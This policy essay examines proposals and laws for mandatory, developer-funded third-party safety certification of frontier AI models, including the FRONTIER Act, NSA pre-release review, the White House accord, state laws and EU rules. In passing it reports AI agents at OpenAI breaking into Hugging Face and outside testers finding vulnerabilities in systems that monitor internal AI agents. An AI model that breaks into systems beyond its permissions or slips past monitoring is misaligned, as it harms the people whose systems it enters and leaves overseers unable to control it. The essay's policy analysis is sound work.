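# Mandatory third-party safety certification of advanced AI models, paid for by their developers

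## What the rule would require and the case for it

Mandatory third-party safety certification would require a company that trains one of the most capable AI models to obtain a safety certificate from an outside body before releasing the model, and to pay for the testing behind the certificate. Other industries have long had broadly similar requirements. In the United States, some certification of aircraft became compulsory in 1926, and approval of medicines before sale became compulsory after a preparation of sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026).

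A developer (the company or other body that trains or substantially modifies a model) would need a certificate before releasing any model above a set threshold of capability. Some proposals base the threshold on something easier to measure, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The developer would apply to a certifier, pay a fee, and hand over the model with an account of its safeguards. For some weeks, the certifier's staff would try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, look for behavior nobody asked for, and attack the safeguards. If the model and its safeguards met the standard, the developer would receive a certificate and could release the model. If not, the developer would have to fix what failed and apply again before release. After a large change to the model, or when the certificate expired, the developer would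 need recertification, which repeats all or part of the process.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines nearly the same rule, which it calls a release gate. Regulators would authorise the release of high-risk models based on independent tests. If the tests did not show acceptable safety, regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. The proposal also allows for tests during training. This matters because a model can do damage before it reaches the release gate. In 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was running internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

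### Certification and its neighbours

Certification here means a written statement by an outside body that a model, and the developer's safeguards for it, meet a set standard. This follows ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for testing and inspection, which defines certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons" (quoted in IAF's *What is certification?*, 2021). Attestation means issuing a statement, after a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. A note to the definition, reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, adds that the statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. Certifying a model therefore doesn't guarantee that it will do no harm.

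When the developer makes the statement about its own model, it is a self-declaration. In licensing, or accreditation, a public authority recognises that a certifier is competent and independent enough to certify models. Several US bills call a private body with such a licence an independent verification organization (IVO).

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. A certifier may use its findings, but they don't by themselves determine whether the model passes. An audit is an outside check of whether a developer's claims are true and its practices are what it says they are or what a standard requires. It can cover the whole company, including its security and how managers make safety decisions. An audit's assurance level is the degree of confidence it can support, given the access and checking behind it. An audit differs from certification when the developer wrote the standard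 it is audited against. A developer that faithfully followed a weak safety plan could pass an audit against that plan but should fail certification against an outside standard.

People confuse these terms often enough that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had to explain in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude as audits. METR had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect release.

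### Three parts that come apart

The rule makes certification compulsory, applies it to models that reach a certain level of capability, and requires developers to pay for it. A legislature can adopt any one of these provisions without the others.

Illinois requires audits of developers but does not require particular models to pass one before release. From 2028, the largest developers there must undergo an outside audit every year, according to The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would also require outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A law can also require evaluation without settling who pays for it. A draft law that Anthropic has promoted would require periodic outside evaluation of developers and let them pay the evaluators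 only where payment does not affect independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

A government could also use a capability trigger on its own, only to choose which models its staff will test at public expense or which developers must publish a safety report. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for rules that were both capability-based and mandatory, with evaluation before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

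Companies have also paid for inspection without any general duty to do so. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) traces the TÜV inspection bodies to an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. Similarly, Anthropic now funds the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate its practices from inside the company, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

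It helps to judge the parts of a bill separately, because the arguments for them differ. Someone can accept every reason for compulsory certification, for example, and still think taxpayers should fund it.

### The case for the rule

The case for mandatory certification starts with the fact that a developer can lose at most what it owns, even if its model contributes to a much larger disaster. If a model helps someone release a pathogen, most of the loss falls on people who neither built the model nor bought it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the disaster would cost $5 trillion, the developer is worth $500 billion, and a precaution would lower the probability of the disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $5 billion to society as a whole but only $500 million to the developer's shareholders, who on financial grounds alone would reject it if it cost $1 billion. In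 general, the public should value a precaution at Δp × D, where Δp is the fall in probability and D is the damage, while the developer values it at Δp × min(D, W), where W is the developer's worth.

Commercial pressure narrows this gap. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs an institute that promotes AI auditing, expects that large customers, insurers and investors may all come to demand audits. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, Kahn (2026) adds that a listed developer without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits. But customers, insurers and shareholders look after their own losses, not those of bystanders, and some insurers exclude AI-related harm altogether. Damage to reputation is also a weaker discipline than it looks, because it spreads to other companies. The accident at the Three Mile Island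 nuclear plant set back the whole nuclear industry, so safer operators also suffered for one operator's failure. Some gap remains, though it is hard to say how much.

So far this is an argument for doing something, and not yet for certification. What points to certification is that outsiders cannot see what they would need to see in order to judge safety. Public documents, as Brundage and colleagues complain, rarely show the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Part of the secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model might help to build a weapon would be useful to people who want one. The effect on the market is bad all the same. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one at lower cost, and buyers cannot tell them apart. (Several authors of that paper work at organisations that perform outside assessments,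 and so have an interest in the demand for them. The argument does not depend on their word.)

Probably the most serious objection to the rule is that even a certifier with full access would not be able to judge safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Supporters can reply that imperfect tests still find real faults. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. A certifier would also check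 some plain matters of fact, such as whether a safeguard exists and whether the developer ran the test it reports.

That reply is a stronger argument for outside inspection than for a pass mark. If tests miss much of what a model will do, a certificate may reassure people more than it should. Financial auditors call this problem the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit as proof that there was no fraud, while auditors promise much less. A rule can reduce the danger by requiring the certifier to state what it tested and how confident it is, but I don't expect readers of a certificate to study the caveats.

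Developers that assess the safety of their own models have a conflict of interest. Self-assessment would spare everyone the cost and delay of outside certification, and the developer is in some ways the best-informed judge. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Most of the researchers able to evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. But the company that decides whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its managers can press safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters are the usual warning about letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

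An outside certifier that depends on a developer's fees may also be lenient. But a law can change who picks and pays the certifier, while it can't remove a developer's interest in its own release date. There is also some direct evidence that outsiders find flaws that insiders miss. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise by two people at OpenAI had a similar result. Neither exercise shows that the companies' own staff had been lenient, since they may have just overlooked the flaws, but an outside check is useful against either problem.

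The argument for charging developers is known in environmental law as "polluter pays". A developer creates the cost of checking a dangerous model by choosing to build it, and taxpayers who may never use the model have no obvious reason to cover that cost. Charging developers for the hours that certifiers spend also gives them a financial reason to build models that are easier to inspect. With public funding, a developer would pay no more in fees for a model that takes a year to check than for one that takes a week.

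The case for charging developers rather than taxpayers is that a small number of companies create the risk. One objection is that the public benefits when a disaster is prevented, so it should fund certification through taxes, as it funds fire brigades. But nearly every household creates the risk that fire brigades guard against. Another objection is that developers will pass the fee on to customers. If they do, the people who use the model will pay for checking it, which is roughly what the principle requires.

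The effect on small companies is a more serious objection. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to bear even a light audit might give up on launching a product. A high threshold protects most of them, because a company that can afford to train a model near the frontier can usually afford to have it tested. But it does not protect a small company that becomes a developer by substantially modifying someone else's powerful model. "Developer-pays" covers any arrangement in which developers bear the cost, whether or not they choose the certifier, including a compulsory levy paid into a common fund.

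The practical argument for fees, besides the moral one, is that fee income grows with the number of models to test. An agency with a fixed budget has less to spend on each model as the number rises. If Britain's AI Security Institute spent its entire budget of about £66 million a year on testing, ten models would get £6.6 million each, and sixty would get £1.1 million each. A fixed fee per model would keep that amount the same however many models there were. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* makes the related claim that testing infrastructure inside government is unlikely to meet growing demand, though Scale sells testing and would gain if people believed this.

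Legislatures can raise budgets, however, and extra money does not immediately produce skilled testers, who are scarce. Fee income also falls when releases slow down, while the certifier must still pay its staff. Certifiers paid per certificate may also rush. Still, predictable income lets a certifier hire and train people ahead of demand, and a levy can steady that income in years with few releases. The argument supports charging developers rather than relying on an annual appropriation, but it is not a reason to prefer private certifiers, because a public agency can charge fees too.

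### How outside testing works today

Outside testing is now mostly voluntary, and the developer negotiates the terms. Evaluators work under individually drafted, confidential contracts and rely on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that they often get limited access, limited information and little time. In early October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted no approval rights over the full text of reports. Within days Anthropic had given six METR employees access close to that of its own risk staff and had no veto over their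 findings, but evaluators in its lowest tier still need approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November were more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Philanthropy and developers' own payments fund outside testing, a mixture that Koivula and Tlaie call brittle. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

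Governments intervene even where safety checks are voluntary. Six companies promised in a White House accord of September 2026 to work with outside auditors, and three months earlier the White House had told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 model. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, called the result a de facto licensing regime and said it had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release. A developer in that position can be made to hold back a model without knowing what would get it approved, which is one reason even a company that dislikes regulation might prefer a certificate with written criteria.

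### The main alternatives

A government agency could test models itself at public expense. It would then have no client to please, and it could draw on secret intelligence about threats. But governments may not be able to hire and keep enough specialists to follow a field that moves this fast.

Published safety reports cost less than certification, cause no delay, and let any critic examine a developer's reasoning. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. With reports alone, readers still have to trust the developer's account of what it did.

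Legal liability lets developers choose their own precautions and makes them compensate the people they harm. It applies after the harm has occurred, and a court cannot collect more than the developer owns or has insured. Liability can also be combined with controls on release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes both a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models.

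The last option is to make no special rule and rely on existing law and the demands of customers, insurers and investors. This avoids fixing a standard while the science of testing is unsettled. It would be the right choice if the risks turned out to be small, or if the tests were so uninformative that a certificate would mislead more people than it protected.

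## What current laws, bills and pledges require

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union required developers to get an outside safety certificate before releasing a frontier model. Several laws, bills and pledges contain parts of such a rule. They can be compared by whether they are compulsory, what triggers them, who pays for the outside work, and whether a bad result can stop a release. Most do not allow a bad result to stop a release.

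### Who falls under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text is a House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after the original training run. Every company that trains such a model would have to publish a report on it by the time of release, including the results of its risk assessments. The company would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control or a theft of the model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred.

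Developers with higher revenue and AI spending have heavier duties. A "large" developer, together with its affiliates, has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Very large developers have additional duties on top of those that apply to large ones.

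A developer counts as large only if it exceeds both the revenue figure and the spending figure. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on training but sold almost nothing would therefore owe no audit, however capable its model was. The Act creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the scheme, but that official could not close this gap by regulation, because he or she can only raise the thresholds. The official also cannot lower the compute figure, even though developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computation.

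### What auditors and IVOs would do

A large developer would have to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each year it would have to hire an independent auditor to check whether it follows that framework. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no government licence. Developers would write their own frameworks, but the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment, and how strict the frameworks are would depend largely on those requirements.

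An adverse audit would not by itself block a release. The auditor would describe any serious departures from the framework and recommend improvements, and the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the Act requires developers to follow their frameworks, so an adverse audit would be evidence of a violation, for which the Attorney General could seek an injunction and a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

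Very large developers would also have to hire an IVO licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would have a harder task than the auditor, because it would have to judge whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough. It would cover both the models the developer releases and those it uses only internally. It would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time.

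The IVO would judge all this against the Act's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps with a weapon, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes human control. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

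This standard is weaker than it may sound. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would bring $200 billion of benefits a year and carry a 1 percent annual chance of a $5 trillion disaster. On a literal reading the model passes, because its benefits exceed the expected loss of $50 billion a year (0.01 × $5 trillion), though few people would call that risk acceptable. The standard also allows more danger the more useful a model is. The Under Secretary's rules on how IVOs must conduct assessments could make the test stricter in practice, but they could hardly replace the definition.

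The duty to retain an IVO would also start late, a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first IVO able to take on a client or 90 days after a developer became very large, whichever came later. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, so even if they were on time, developers wouldn't need an IVO for about a year and a half, plus however long the first licence took. If no applicant qualified for a licence, the duty would never begin.

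### Continuing assessment without a certificate

Once an IVO reports, the developer has 14 days to tell the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommended corrections. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer must send the government that opinion and a summary of the findings, and publish a redacted copy.

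A faster procedure applies if new information or a new capability convinces the IVO that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The IVO must file a supplemental report within seven days. The developer and the IVO then each have seven days to respond, and the government must receive both responses within 21 days of the developer getting the report.

None of this requires a developer to hold a certificate before releasing a model. A developer could finish a model the day after an IVO's report and release it the same day, as long as it also published the report required of every frontier developer. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment, for example after a substantial change to a model, but the order would not suspend the release.

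The Act also leaves unclear whether a developer would have to follow its IVO's recommendations. A developer would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for missing the deadlines, refusing the IVO access or misrepresenting its response. If it truthfully reported an inadequate response, the IVO would say so in an opinion that the government would read, but the Act sets no penalty for the inadequacy itself. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might fill the gap, although Congress may intend that phrase to apply only to IVOs. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, supports the Act but wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

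Continuing assessment has one advantage over a certificate. An IVO with standing access might notice a problem inside the company, like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, months before anyone proposed to release the model. A legislature could require both continuing assessment and certification.

### Emergency orders, fees and penalties

The Act would separately let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary would decide whether to act and could do so without a referral.

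The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would rest on a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger left no time. It could ask for a hearing within 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a new finding. Courts could review a final order, but before one was issued they could hear only constitutional challenges to the provisional order.

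How often the Secretary could use this power depends on how "imminent catastrophic risk" is interpreted. The Act loosely defines it as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of harm. Read literally, the definition covers a model that is dangerous now but not about to hurt anyone, though a cautious Secretary might read "imminent" in its ordinary sense and wait. Either way, the government would have to show that a model was too dangerous, whereas under certification the developer would have to show that it was safe enough.

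The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An informal instruction like the one that held back GPT-5.6 would be unenforceable if it were based on that risk. Developers may like this part of the bill most.

Defying an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

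Registration is the closest thing in the Act to a condition of release. To develop, release or operate a frontier model, a large developer would have to file a statement of its ownership and contacts, renew it each year, and pay a fee. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, a small sum for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI. The fee would cover only the cost of running the register. The developer hires and pays the auditor and the IVO, but taxpayers would apparently fund the government's supervision of them.

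### How the bill has changed

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. The draft also covered other subjects, from teacher training to cybersecurity. Obernolte and Trahan then split it into 11 bills for different committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

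The June draft had one upper tier instead of two. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the draft, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have needed a licensed IVO to audit its compliance and judge whether its framework was adequate. The July bill extends compliance audits to developers with much less revenue, but requires a judgement of the framework's adequacy only for the very largest.

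Under the June draft, the licensing authority was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. CAISI would have received $100 million a year for three years and could have charged fees to IVOs and large developers. The July bill gives the licensing role to the new Under Secretary and drops the wider power to charge fees. It also cuts the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours and adds the emergency orders, which do not appear in the summary of the June draft.

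The most disputed change concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The June draft would have blocked state laws aimed at the development of AI models for three years. The July version has no expiry date but a narrower scope. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July bill names current laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets, though a state could argue that an existing duty is not new.

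At least one critic, the consumer advocacy group Public Knowledge, now backs the bill because of the narrower clause, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Trade groups for technology companies still want one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) argued at a panel in Washington on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, criticized the idea of a three-year block on state laws, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The July text no longer contains a three-year clause, but it would block state audit laws indefinitely, so his objection applies more strongly to it.

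In September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's requirement for outside assessment, the first time the company had backed such a mandate at federal level. A spokesperson told CBS News that OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill. Its support for outside assessment may still matter, because OpenAI would fall in the top tier. According to Saxena, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, counts outside auditing among the few measures that both developers and safety advocates support.

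LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows the bill still before the Energy and Commerce Committee, with a further referral to the Science Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a version that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The new version would also require more incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build new models. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead alone.

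Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, which probably improves the chances of a stricter version. But they will need President Trump's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

### Government review before release

Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would bar developers from releasing a covered model until the government had examined it. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, access to a covered model before first releasing it or deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would examine whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological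 weapons. The Commerce Department would write the rules for covered models.

The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. A developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway. This would protect developers from a slow agency, but if the NSA were understaffed, models would be deployed without a completed review, perhaps when several developers released models at once.

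Of the American texts described here, this one comes closest to a certification rule in its effect on releases, but the government would review the models instead of private testers. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviewers. The clearance argument is a good one for weapons risks, where the most useful comparisons may be secret. It is weaker for questions such as whether a model deceives its users, which the NSA's review would not cover anyway.

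Third Way, a centre-left think tank, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, have also proposed mandatory government review before release. The White House has so far kept its own reviews formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this framework does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

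The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The bill does not require outside testing, though Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing and audits. It might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that preceded it by days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test with an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers incidents outside structured testing.

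### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight.

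On 3 December officials and the companies set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By then they are also to announce a process for introducing controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

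A weakness of this schedule is that each company is supposed to hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may begin with little to audit against. The standards are also internal, so it is unclear how much they will differ between companies. The companies will pay the auditors they hire. The commitments apply to the signatories regardless of their models' capabilities, and do not bind developers that did not sign.

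The published milestones specify no consequence for a bad audit. A company that ignored its auditor would risk embarrassment, and perhaps trouble with an administration that has already held back a model. Those risks may influence companies more than the word "voluntary" suggests, but they are hard to predict and depend on who is in office. The White House is considering turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

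### State laws

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and finds that only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires third-party audits. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would take over outside auditing, so the Illinois audits, which start in 2028, might never take place if Congress passed it. Trahan's rewrite would allow the Illinois audits if they were stricter than the federal audits.

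New York's RAISE Act requires no outside audit, although it is sometimes grouped with the Illinois law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as California's SB 53 already requires.

Connecticut is trying voluntary certification. SB 5, a broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026, sets up a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A company certified by one of them would have an advantage in court if it were sued, though not complete protection, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*.

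California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from tort liability, the duty to compensate people they harm, if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would work.

Rewards of this kind avoid the political fight over a mandate, and they let a state find out whether IVOs can do the job before anyone depends on them. But a voluntary certificate mainly attracts developers that expect to pass. A developer with a doubtful model can skip certification, release the model anyway and accept a weaker position in court. And if an IVO wrongly certifies a model, the reward weakens the legal claims of the people the model has harmed.

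The Institute's essay opposes all such schemes, including the FRONTIER Act, arguing that developers would typically choose and pay the bodies that judge them. It proposes that the law require liability insurance instead.

### The EU's external evaluation duty

The European Union already requires outside evaluation, with large exceptions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's figure. The developer must evaluate such a model and reduce the risks. One way to comply is to follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Developers that decline to sign the Code, as Meta did, must show that they comply by other means.

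Developers that sign the Code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one whose risks they have already assessed and found acceptable, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the model's risks.

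The Code's exception for developers that search for qualified evaluators and find none is sensible while evaluators are scarce, because without it the shortage would block releases. But it gives developers little reason to help increase the number of evaluators. A developer that offered unattractive terms and found no one to accept them might well comply with the letter of the Code.

When outside evaluators do the work, they only supply evidence. The developer appoints them, and so presumably pays them, and it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether to release the model. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can stop or reverse a release by requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models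 date from August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use them.

The table sets these instruments against the four questions.

| Instrument | Compulsory? | Trigger | Who pays for outside work | Can a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, large developers (bill) | Yes: annual audit | 10^26 operations; over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Developer | Not directly; a court could issue an injunction |
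| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (bill) | Yes: also a licensed IVO, reporting at least every six months | 10^26 operations; over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Developer | Only if the Secretary of Commerce issues an emergency order |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Yes: NSA review | Covered models, under Commerce Department rules | No private assessor; apparently the government | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline |
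| White House accord (pledge) | No | Being one of six signatories | Signatory | No stated mechanism |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes: annual audit from 2028 | Being one of the largest developers | Developer | No |
| New York RAISE Act (law, in effect from 2027) | No outside audit | None for audits | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Connecticut SB 5 pilot (law) | No | Developer's choice | Typically the developer | No; the developer only misses an advantage in court |
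| California SB 813 (failed bill) | No | Developer's choice | Typically the developer | No; the developer would only have missed a liability shield |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary code under a binding law) | For signatories, with exceptions | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Presumably the developer | Not by the evaluator's decision; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

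## Deciding which models must be certified

Certification should apply to the models that could do serious damage, but nobody can be sure which models those are until someone has tested them. Requiring every developer to run the full tests would leave the law with no threshold, and exempting untested models would mean guessing that they are safe. Legislators therefore have to start with something easier to measure than danger, and accept that some harmless models will go through certification (false positives) and some dangerous ones will avoid it (false negatives).

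The largest developers can more easily decide which models need stricter safeguards, because they test their own models anyway. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and limits on release. A regulator, however, needs a trigger it can check from outside, preferably before the model exists.

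### Five possible triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier safety bill, recommends choosing a trigger that fits the law's purpose. It also considers when the trigger's value becomes known, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table compares five possible triggers on these criteria.

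| Trigger | What it measures | Who can check it | When it is known | Typical false positive | Typical false negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Size of the training effort | A regulator with records from the developer or its cloud provider | Roughly before training, exactly afterwards | A large but inefficient model | A small model distilled from a strong one |
| Dangerous capability | Ability to help with, say, a cyberattack | Skilled testers with access to the model | After training | A model that does well on the test but would be little use to a real attacker | A model whose testers failed to bring out what it can do |
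| General benchmark score | Broad knowledge, reasoning and coding | Anyone who can run the model | After training | A good all-round model with strong safeguards and no hazardous skills | A narrow biology model |
| Distance behind the best model | Closeness to the frontier | Anyone who can run both models | After training, and it changes when a rival releases something better | A leading model at a time when even the best are harmless | An older or weaker model that can still do damage |
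| Developer's revenue or spending | Size of the company | Financial auditors and tax authorities | Before training | A rich company that trains a modest model | A small laboratory with a strong model |

Dangerous capability is the criterion that best fits the purpose of a certification law. But people disagree about which risk evaluations to trust, and the results come only after training. If a developer learns then that rules about training data applied to it, it is too late to follow them.

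Training compute is the only model property in the table that a developer can estimate in advance. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), describes two ways to calculate it. One uses the design of the model: C ≈ 6 × N × D, where C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters active at each step and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to learn from it. A model with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

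The other method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. For 50,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of peak for 70 days, the answer is again about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. In practice the two methods agree to within a factor of two. Erben and colleagues prefer the chip method for regulation because it reveals less about the developer's design.

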